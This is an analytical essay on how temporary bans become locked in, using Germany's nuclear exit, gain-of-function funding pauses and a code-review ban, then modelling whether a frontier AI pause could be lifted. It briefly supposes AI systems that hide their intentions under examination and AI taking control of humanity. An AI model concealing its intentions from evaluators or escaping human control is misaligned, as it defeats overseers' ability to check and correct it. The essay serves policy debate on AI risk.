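Keeping a choice open has value only if people change course once they learn that they chose wrongly. In the calculation, the support-desk firm could pick the better act as soon as the news arrived. Governments and organisations often find this much harder. Lock-in is the process by which a choice becomes costly or politically hard to reverse, and it can affect even a rule that a committee could easily delete. Markus Armbruster wrote that relaxing a policy is easier than tightening it. That is true of the text of QEMU's ban on AI-written code, but whether it is true in practice depends on what people do while the ban is in force.

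Germany's exit from nuclear power is a well-documented case. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government announced a three-month "nuclear moratorium" to re-examine the safety of its reactors. According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, the government immediately shut down every plant that had started up by 1980. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to give up nuclear power. Eight reactors lost their permission to run that August, and the last three closed on 15 April 2023.

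Friedrich Merz became Germany's chancellor in 2025. His party had called the final nuclear plant closures a mistake, but in March 2026 he told journalists, "The decision is irreversible," and said he regretted it (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*, 2026). Several kinds of lock-in contributed to the path from a three-month review to that statement, and each can also affect a stance towards AI.

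### People and plans that depend on the policy

Once a policy is in force, people make plans that assume it will continue, and they stand to lose if it ends. Germany's nuclear phase-out became the basis for a second policy, the search for a permanent store for highly radioactive waste. A government-appointed ethics commission wrote that agreement on a store was closely linked to a definite closing date for the reactors. The Bundestag passed a law on the search in 2013. BASE, which oversees the search, calls the phase-out a central prerequisite for the search's success, partly because a fixed closing date determines how much waste the store must hold.

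A government that restarted the reactors would therefore risk reviving the older, bitter dispute about nuclear waste. In the 1970s politicians chose the village of Gorleben as the site for a waste store. The village became a symbol of resistance for hundreds of thousands of opponents of nuclear power, and the store was never built.

People who never shared the original reason for a policy may also come to want it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay about proposals to halt AI development, warns that people who fear for their jobs or prefer things as they are could work to keep a temporary halt in place. Similarly, suppose the software project's maintainers ban AI-written code because of hidden defects, and the ban attracts volunteers who dislike AI for other reasons. Evidence that the defects have gone would not change those volunteers' minds, and by then they might be doing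 much of the project's work.

### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a ban usually have to show that an activity is dangerous enough to stop. Once the ban is in place, people who want to resume the activity usually have to show that it is safe enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has to prove the case loses, so a ban can stay in force on evidence that would not have justified adopting it.

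US funding for *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, illustrates the shift. On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted between mammals. The National Institutes of Health's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause on 19 December 2017, but researchers then faced broader rules than in 2014. The earlier framework had covered proposals that might produce H5N1 bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. Its replacement required a special review before funding for any project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017)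 describes the new framework as a condition for lifting the pause.

The government tightened its rules again in July 2026, when it banned federal support for gain-of-function research that it classes as dangerous. Projects with "potential" dangerous features can still receive money, but only after an independent third party has reviewed them, according to a summary by Clemson University.

Placing the burden on researchers seems reasonable when an accident could start a pandemic. But it also makes a restriction harder to lift, and how much harder depends on the standard of proof. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* considers a rule that would require companies to prove an AI system safe before releasing it. It argues that if a system might hide its intentions even under close examination, companies may be unable to meet that standard for a very long time. The maintainers would make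 the same mistake if they promised to lift their ban once somebody proves that AI-written code contains no hidden defects, because human contributors have never been able to prove that about their own code.

### Skills, suppliers and investment

A parliament can repeal a nuclear phase-out law within weeks, but it cannot restore a dismantled reactor. German law requires operators to start dismantling a plant as soon as it closes. Just after winning the February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz proposed a moratorium on dismantling, to preserve the option of using the plants later. He said that reactors "are not like a desk lamp that you can turn on and off". The former operators were unenthusiastic, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s former reactor operators lukewarm on Merz’s nuclear “dismantling moratorium” idea*. One of them, EnBW, was already dismantling all five of its reactors,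 and its chief executive said that reversing the work would take many years and enormous investment.

Markus Krebber, the head of the energy company RWE, told investors that restarting closed nuclear plants would require federal and state permits, help with training qualified staff, and a long-term contract for the electricity (S&P Global, *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype*, 2024). He said a restart would take three or four years, so the plants would come back into service under the next government, which might reverse the policy again. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and cancelled the extension in 2011. Each time a government reverses a policy, investors have more reason to demand protection before they pay for the next reversal.

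Krebber contrasted his plants with Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation Energy, planned to restart to supply electricity to Microsoft. He said the American plant had been easier to bring back because it was fully mothballed. Keeping idle equipment in working order costs money, but it preserves the option of restarting it, which owners give up when they dismantle it.

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts wrote to Merz that Germany's recently closed nuclear plants could technically run again. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports their argument that the expertise has survived, because reactors of German or similar design are operating or under construction in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina. The letter relies on a study by Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German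 group that campaigns for nuclear power. The study concludes that owners could modernise up to 14 reactors, but it urges a quick decision because dismantling does further damage, and its schedule assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027.

The companies that would have to do the work are less hopeful. Nadia Jakobi, the finance chief of the energy company E.ON, said in 2024 that bringing the plants back made no economic sense, even if it was technically possible. Krebber also said, "It's not impossible." The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the price. For a wager argument, the exit counts as irreversible if undoing it would cost a great deal compared with what was originally at stake, and that cost rises as the dismantling continues.

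Unlike a country that gives up nuclear power, a software project that bans AI-written code has no reactors to dismantle, but it can lose skills as well as contributors. Maintainers who never review such code will have no practice at it when they lift the ban.

### Reputation and identity

Merz also faces a political obstacle. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) explains that his conservative alliance favours nuclear power but would need votes from Alternative for Germany, a far-right party he refuses to work with, to get a Bundestag majority for bringing it back. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, reject new reactors. The Greens campaigned hard against nuclear power and pushed through the first phase-out when they governed with the Social Democrats.

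A party that has built its reputation on a position has more to lose by abandoning it than a party that adopted it because of a cost estimate. Voters may see the change as a betrayal, whatever the evidence. A party's attachment to its position cannot fully explain Germany's nuclear exit, since Angela Merkel, a conservative chancellor, reversed her own government's extension of the reactors' lives in 2011. But it helps explain why a chancellor who regrets the exit does not try to undo it.

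One country's stance can also become a model for others. In Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), Alexander Kaufman recalls asking a representative of a Spanish clean-energy trade association in 2024 what it would take for Spain to drop its plan to close its reactors. She pointed to Germany and said, "We are following them." Spain's conservative parties, which support nuclear power, won the general election of November 2026, though Kaufman notes that energy was by no means the deciding issue. Spain's reactors supplied roughly a fifth of its electricity in 2024. A Spanish government could abandon the plan by keeping working plants open, which should cost far less than reviving dismantled ones.

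Being listed in a public catalogue of AI bans may attract users and donors to an open-source project. Lifting the ban would then disappoint them as well as change a rule.

### Switching costs after adoption

Adopting AI can also become hard to reverse, although the maintainers who wanted to invest early assumed that they could simply drop the tools.

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The chairmen accept that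 American firms choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems.

Their warning rests on what happened with earlier Chinese products. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Similarly, by the time the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models in December 2025, police departments, farmers, construction companies and power grid operators were all using drones made by DJI. The chairmen concluded that removing such technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars, and that the same pattern is emerging in AI (House Homeland Security Committee,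 2026).

Smalley reports this as a warning that removing AI models would take several years. But the chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". The longer estimate comes from radio equipment, which workers have to take down from towers. Software is usually quicker to replace, so the comparison with Huawei probably overstates how long a single company would need to switch.

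The chairmen have a better argument about the country as a whole, which is that models can be hard to trace. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A company can replace the model only if it knows it is using it. The report recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components inside a product, which would make a later withdrawal easier whether or not the chairmen are right about the danger.

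Widespread use can add to switching costs through *network effects*, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on relations with China, Luong (2026) describes how many developers adopt Chinese open models and build improved versions, which attract more developers. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A firm that abandons Qwen gives up easy use of that shared work along with its own adaptations.

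The chairmen add that Chinese suppliers are changing their terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model keeps its copy, so it is less exposed than a customer of an online service. It would be more exposed if it had built its products expecting a better free model every few months.

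### Measures announced as temporary

Past restrictions provide some evidence about how often temporary ones end. The measures below often come up in debates about pausing a technology, except for the 2025 pause, which is too recent.

| Measure | Began | Announced length or condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary halt to some recombinant-DNA experiments** | July 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | Most work resumed under safeguards after a conference in February 1975 |
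| **US funding pause on gain-of-function research** | October 2014 | Until a review of risks and benefits | Case-by-case review replaced it in December 2017 |
| **Second US funding pause on gain-of-function research** | May 2025 | Until a new policy was ready | A ban on federal funding for dangerous work replaced it in July 2026 |
| **German nuclear moratorium** | March 2011 | Three months | A phase-out law followed in August 2011, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 |
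| **Halt to nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union** | November 1958 | One year, under the American offer | It broke down in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere |
| **EU halt to approvals of new genetically modified crops** | October 1998 | Until new rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals resumed in May 2004, but many countries still forbid growing the crops |

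*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoria into those that people lift quickly and those that later become indefinite bans. Several cases fit this division awkwardly. The paper counts the halt to nuclear tests among the moratoria that became law, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. The permanent ban came from a new agreement, negotiated after the temporary halt had failed. Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops had a mixed result. Governments wrote the labelling rules they had asked for, and approvals for import resumed, but since 2015 national governments have been free to forbid cultivation, and more than half have done so.

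The author counts the 2014 gain-of-function pause among those that ended quickly, which was a fair description at the time. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order that stopped funding again until the government had developed a safer and more transparent policy, as Axios reported in *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for the affected work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. By September, the White House had missed its own deadline for the new policy, Reason (2025) reported. The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that it banned federal support for dangerous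 gain-of-function work.

Both pauses on gain-of-function research had a stated condition for ending, and officials met it both times, but the research resumed after only one of them. A promise to maintain a pause "until a new policy is ready" guarantees that the pause will end but not that the research will resume, since the new policy may be a permanent ban. A promise to resume if a particular experiment gives a particular result would be a much stronger commitment.

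The restrictions that ended early also differed from the others in who wanted them to end. The biologists who stopped their own experiments in 1974 were keen to resume them and knew which hazards they had to discuss first. Virologists had a direct interest in ending the 2014 pause, and they kept up their skills by doing other research during it. In Germany, by contrast, a large anti-nuclear movement had already won one phase-out law, and the amendment of August 2011 restored the limits on each plant's output that parliament had set in 2002. Because the moratorium created a new majority for an old policy, it is hard to say how much of what followed was lock-in and how much was a decision that many Germans had wanted for decades.

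How much people missed the banned activity also seems to have mattered. The 1963 treaty left the nuclear powers free to test underground, so they could accept it indefinitely, and European farmers still had conventional seed. This is a problem for the wager argument, which recommends a stance both because it imposes little burden and because people can drop it later. A ban that imposes little burden each year is less likely to meet organised opposition, so it may stay in force long after the original reasons for it have gone.

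These explanations come after the fact, and six cases are too few to test them. The cases also don't give a base rate (the share of all temporary measures that become permanent), because the result depends on which examples are chosen. The paused activity broadly resumed in two of the six measures in the table, or a third. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also lists a partial moratorium that the US Food and Drug Administration imposed on genetic screening in 2013, which ended quickly. Adding it raises the share that resumed to three in seven, or 43 per cent. Also adding the moratoria on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genomes, which the paper lists too, lowers it to a third again.

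The choice of examples is probably also biased, because people are more likely to remember a moratorium that lasted for decades or ended in a fight than a temporary rule that a university or town council quietly dropped after a year. An unbiased count would have to start with a complete list of temporary measures, drawn up before anyone looked at how they ended.

The maintainers need to know how likely a ban is to continue after the reasons for it have disappeared. Even a complete count would not measure this, since some restrictions last because the reasons for them still hold. Few people want to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and BASE argues that Russia's attack on Ukraine has strengthened the case against nuclear power, because reactors have become targets in a war.

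### The maintainers' threshold with lock-in

The original break-even probability of 10 per cent, based on losses of 1 unit for refusing good code and 9 for accepting poor code, assumes that the maintainers correct a mistake once they notice it. Suppose instead that if AI proves good, there is a 30 per cent chance that the ban will stay in force anyway, at a further cost of 30 units. If a unit is a month of one maintainer's time, that is two and a half years of work forgone. Then:

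expected loss from refusing good code = 1 + 0.3 × 30 = 10

break-even probability = 10 / (10 + 9) ≈ 53 per cent

The case for the ban now holds only if poor code is more likely than not, even though the maintainers still expect to lift the ban on time in most cases. Much of the original asymmetry came from assuming that they would always lift it on time.

Accepting AI-written code may also become hard to reverse. The code could spread through the program until nobody could remove it, or the volume of changes could grow until the maintainers needed AI to review them. Suppose that if AI proves poor, there is a 30 per cent chance of being locked in this way, which would add a further loss of 40.

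expected loss from accepting poor code = 9 + 0.3 × 40 = 21

break-even probability = 10 / (10 + 21) ≈ 32 per cent

The result depends on how likely the ban is to stick, which nobody knows. In the table below, the further costs stay at 30 for refusal and 40 for acceptance.

| Chance that the ban sticks if AI is good | Break-even if acceptance never sticks | Break-even if acceptance has a 30% chance of sticking |
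|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10% | 5% |
| **5%** | 22% | 11% |
| **10%** | 31% | 16% |
| **30%** | 53% | 32% |

When acceptance is fully reversible, a 5 per cent chance that the ban will outlast its purpose is enough to double the threshold. The effect is large because the maintainers originally put the loss from a needless ban at only 1 unit, and even a small chance of a much longer ban can add more than that to the expected loss. The same addition makes less difference to the loss from accepting poor code, which was already 9. If lock-in adds 9 units to the loss from refusing, it has to add 81 to the loss from accepting before the threshold returns to 10 per cent. If the further loss from lock-in is 40 units, even acceptance that was certain to stick would add only 40, which would lower the threshold only to 17 per cent.

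If a maintainer puts the chance of poor code at 30 per cent, she should support the ban when only acceptance could become hard to reverse, and oppose it when only the ban could. If both could, the figures above give her an expected loss of 7 units from refusing and 6.3 from accepting, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in her estimates. She would do better to ask which policy would be harder to abandon than to refine her forecast of AI quality.

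Bonzini proposed relaxing QEMU's ban eleven months after the project adopted it, which suggests that bans don't always last. His proposal kept tighter limits on core code, where acceptance is most likely to become permanent. A project that accepts AI-written patches could make its decision easier to undo by requiring contributors to label them. If the code turned out poor, the maintainers would know which patches to inspect first.

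## Could a pause in AI development be lifted again?

The wager argument with the most at stake recommends pausing the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. If the pause turns out to be unnecessary, people wait some years longer for the benefits of better AI. If developers carry on and that turns out to be the mistake, humanity may permanently lose control of the systems or die out. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, makes this case in *Stop!* (2026), a plea to AI developers. He accepts that nobody knows whether future models would take control, but he thinks no objection outweighs the danger. He describes the harm from stopping as "short-term economic pain", because people have barely begun to use the AI that already exists.

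Not all supporters of a pause want a short one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China, and resume slowly if China insisted on racing. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan for a global pause that would last decades, or that its supporters would "fortify" until it could last indefinitely. How good the wager is therefore depends on how much worse an endless pause would be than a short one, and on how likely a short one is to become endless.

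### What a permanent pause would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. His reason is that everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

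He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

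Someone who cares only about how long people now alive can expect to live should therefore prefer launching to never launching, even if she puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success would raise people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

This is not yet an argument against a pause, since a pause is supposed to end. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he finds that a delay of some years is often best. Let *p* be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The expected remaining years of life with a launch in *t* years are:

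*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p* e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving the wait, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best waiting time is zero.

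Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The best delay is then 9.4 years. Much slower or much faster research would shorten it. If research removed only 1 per cent of the risk a year, waiting would achieve too little and people should launch at once, while at 90 per cent a year a wait of 1.7 years would be enough. With the risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by a tenth a year, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

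| Length of the pause | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 50% | 700 |
| **9.4 years** | 19% | 910 |
| **28 years** | 3% | 697 |
| **50 years** | 0.3% | 429 |
| **100 years** | Almost zero | 152 |
| **Permanent** | No launch | 40 |

The pause can overrun its best length by about 18 years before it does worse than no pause at all, so a delay that drags on for a while is not a disaster. A permanent one costs existing people almost everything they could have gained. Bostrom does not calculate how large a chance of permanence a pause can bear, but his formula makes this easy to do. If a pause meant to last 9.4 years has a probability *s* of never ending, it beats an immediate launch when:

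(1 − *s*) × 910 + *s* × 40 > 700

*s* < 24 per cent

The answer changes greatly with the initial risk. The next table keeps the same rate of safety progress.

| Risk of launching now | Best delay | Years of life if launched now | Years of life after the best delay | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | None | 1,330 | 1,330 | No reason to pause |
| **20%** | 8 months | 1,120 | 1,121 | Less than 0.1% |
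| **50%** | 9.4 years | 700 | 910 | 24% |
| **80%** | 13.8 years | 280 | 818 | 69% |

Someone who puts the risk from an immediate launch at 80 per cent should accept a pause even if it will probably be permanent. At 20 per cent, the best pause gains existing people less than one year of life on average, so almost any chance of permanence makes it not worth accepting. Whether a pause would be permanent matters most to people whose estimates fall in between. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. If he thinks an immediate launch would be about that dangerous, and cares only about people now alive, his view of a pause should depend heavily on whether governments would lift it.

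Bostrom tests his result by changing several assumptions. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens the best delay in the basic model, and so does an aversion to gambling with one's life. Expecting a much better life after a successful launch shortens it. None of these changes makes very long delays the best choice in most cases.

The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and slower after that. On this view, a pause is most useful after the system is built but before it is widely deployed, and it often needs to last only months or a few years. In some scenarios, people should hurry through the stage before the system is built, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who accepts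 the wager for a pause could therefore still oppose pausing today.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures, rather than set a date in advance. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, so this version also relies on the reversibility premise.

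### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that ignoring future people would be "a morally glaring omission" (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). If future people count, extinction would take away vastly more than the remaining lives of today's eight billion people. A delay of a few decades would do relatively little harm, because later generations would still enjoy the benefits of AI.

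A permanent pause would still be very harmful on this view, because every later generation would lose the benefits of safe superintelligence and remain exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith himself thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Someone who counts future people therefore need not worry much about a thirty-year pause, but still has to consider whether it would end.

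Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, while Bostrom's assumption of 40 years of remaining life implies 2.5 per cent. Today's population is fairly young, so Carlsmith's figure fits the early years of a pause better, but more people would die each year as that population aged, which makes Bostrom's figure a better fit for a pause of several decades. If 0.75 per cent held throughout, Bostrom's formula would put the best delay in the 50 per cent case at about 20 years instead of 9.4. The best delay is probably somewhere between those two figures.

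Carlsmith prefers to judge each further year of delay separately. A year of waiting exposes individuals to a 0.75 per cent chance of death and, on his rough estimate, civilisation to a 0.1 per cent chance of some catastrophe unrelated to AI. Another year is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least a few years. The same test counts against keeping a pause in force until somebody proves that AI is safe, because the pause might continue long after another year had stopped being worthwhile.

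### How likely is a pause to become indefinite?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no government intervention. The restrictions would have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever. By advanced AI he means systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

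This range should not be compared directly with the 24 per cent above. A restriction that delayed AI by 15 years would count towards Barnett's estimate, yet in Bostrom's model existing people would still be better off with that delay than with an immediate launch at a 50 per cent risk. The estimate also includes cases in which nobody promised a temporary pause. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, or effectively ban it through strict regulation, which Barnett thinks is close to what happened to new nuclear plants in the United States. In his remaining scenario, governments keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after Fukushima. Only this scenario bears on the reversibility premise, and Barnett gives no separate figure for it.

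Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default, partly because of *compute overhang*. During a pause, chips become cheaper and researchers find better algorithms, so developers could train much more powerful systems as soon as it ended. Governments that foresaw this sudden jump might extend the pause, and each extension would make the eventual jump larger.

In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) attributes progress in AI to cheaper computing and rising investment. Because investors are easily scared off, wolajacy argues, a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a period in which funding and interest collapse, and restarting would be hard. Barnett has the opposite worry, that progress would resume too fast for governments to permit it. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times. This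 suggests that a loss of momentum could add years to a pause, perhaps decades, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent halt. Unlike earlier investors, those deciding after a pause would also know that people had already paid for AI on a large scale.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says the worry that a pause would be permanent is badly out of proportion. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little, and thinks development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also suspects that those who fear a permanent pause trust themselves to decide well but not the people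 who come after them.

Grace's reply is strong against the worry that a pause would last *forever*, because every later generation would have to keep choosing it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues against pausing, but its argument supports her here. It contends that AI will come to drive most economic growth, so stopping it would be like stopping electricity in 1880. If a pause deprives people of that much, more and more of them should want it to end. But this pressure depends on people knowing what they are missing, and someone in 1880 who had never used an electric light might not have campaigned for one.

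The reply is much weaker from the standpoint of people now alive. In the 50 per cent case, a pause that ends after a century gives them 152 expected years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch. Grace and Bostrom could agree that a pause would eventually end but disagree about whether it would end soon enough.

### Can a pause both leak and last forever?

Barnett also argues that a pause would be very hard to sustain. He expected developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. If an international ban on making chips raised their price by 1,000 per cent, continued progress could cancel the increase in about a decade, because the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Governments would also have to stop research on hardware and algorithms. Barnett thinks that maintaining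 a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, and that people might keep its habits after they lifted the pause. One reader replied that governments would sooner abandon the pause than accept totalitarian rule. If so, a pause adds little to the danger of tyranny, but it is also unlikely to last.

Carlsmith makes a similar argument about algorithms, which inspectors can't count as they can count chips. One estimate he cites is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every 8 months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could therefore catch up with a paused leader in:

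log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

With a hundredth of the computing power, it would need about 53 months. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or faster if AI did the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably maintain a pause for a few years, which he considers the most valuable ones for safety research, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

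Opponents of a pause often say both that it would not hold and that it would never end. These claims are hard to reconcile if the pause is global, because the cheating that defeated it would also end it. Both can be true if one country stops permanently while others continue. That country would give up the benefits of building AI and still be exposed to systems built elsewhere, so a lasting national pause would be worse than either claim alone suggests.

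Governments that wanted to lift a pause might still find it difficult to do so together. Carlsmith distinguishes *red-lighting*, or stopping further development, from *green-lighting*, or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Within one country, a company could submit its evidence of safety to a regulator that keeps its secrets from competitors, but an international body would need staff from rival powers. If the United States showed such a body how its next system worked, it would have to assume that China would soon have the algorithms and that any secret project could use them too.

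The two governments could agree to share everything, but the leader would then give up its lead. Both might therefore believe that a system was safe but be unable to give each other enough evidence without revealing how to build it. Carlsmith thinks AI tools for checking such evidence might help. He accepts that an emergency could justify stopping first and designing the approval process later, though questions about approval could then soon become urgent.

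### Which pauses are most likely to end?

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security might shift it into the military. The list also includes the risk that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban, or that governments keep extending it.

Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could be extended endlessly. The first is that people tend to give far more weight to an immediate downside than to the same downside later. A swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water may balk at the edge, then decide again a minute later to wait. A government facing a dangerous launch could likewise postpone it each time the date arrived. The second way requires no inconsistency. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they may always have good personal reasons to wait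 a few more decades, and their successors will then have the same reasons. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such repeated delays, but he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

For the same reason, he thinks a pause by one leading developer is the least likely to become permanent. A company that is six months ahead can use that time to work on safety, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. Irving goes further in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) and defends pauses in which a company resumes training if others don't follow. A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An internationally enforced ban is the most likely to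 become permanent, since development could not continue in any country.

The features that make a pause effective therefore largely also make it hard to end. A leading company's pause is the easiest to end but also the least protective because, as Carlsmith points out, it gains only as much time as the company's lead. A wager argument for a global ban can't use the example of a company that pauses for six months to show that the ban would be reversible.

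Supporters of an early pause also argue that it would prepare governments to pause again when the danger was greater, because they would already have inspectors, agreements and some confidence that pausing is possible. Bostrom lists the opposite possibility, that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse the next one. The outcome probably depends on how the first pause ends. If it ended as promised, governments would also have practice at resuming development, which would ease fears of a permanent pause more than anything supporters could say beforehand.

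### Would states keep to a moratorium?

A moratorium between rival powers lasts only as long as each prefers it to racing. Carlsmith gives an example in which both could prefer it, although many critics assume that the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to race, you have reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and leading the world may not be worth that. If it isn't, each side does best to match the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and a country that races because it expects its rival to race can cause the rival to do so.

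Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn this idea into a model with two states. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI if it wins, or pauses, with no such chance. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, so *W* measures the winner's advantage. Both get −*C* if anyone loses control. The model also includes *σ*, the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built, which makes the winner harder to predict. Let *k* be the risk from racing. When the states are equally strong, each will join a pause that the other is keeping if:

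*C* > *W* / (2*k*) × (1 − e^(−*k*/*σ*)) − 1

A state needs a much higher *C* to pause while its rival races. With *k* at 15 per cent, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation of two equally strong states | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low uncertainty** (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, more uncertainty** (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
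| **Smaller advantage, low uncertainty** (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each does what it expects the other to do, so a moratorium depends on each state trusting the other to pause. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

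A government that believed losing control could mean extinction would surely put *C* above 1.6, and many would put it above 8.9. A moratorium can therefore suit selfish states in the model, but whether it suits actual states depends on what their leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert warnings, summits and opinion polls since 2023. Several of the polls were conducted only once, so they show how worried people were at the time but not whether worry was growing.

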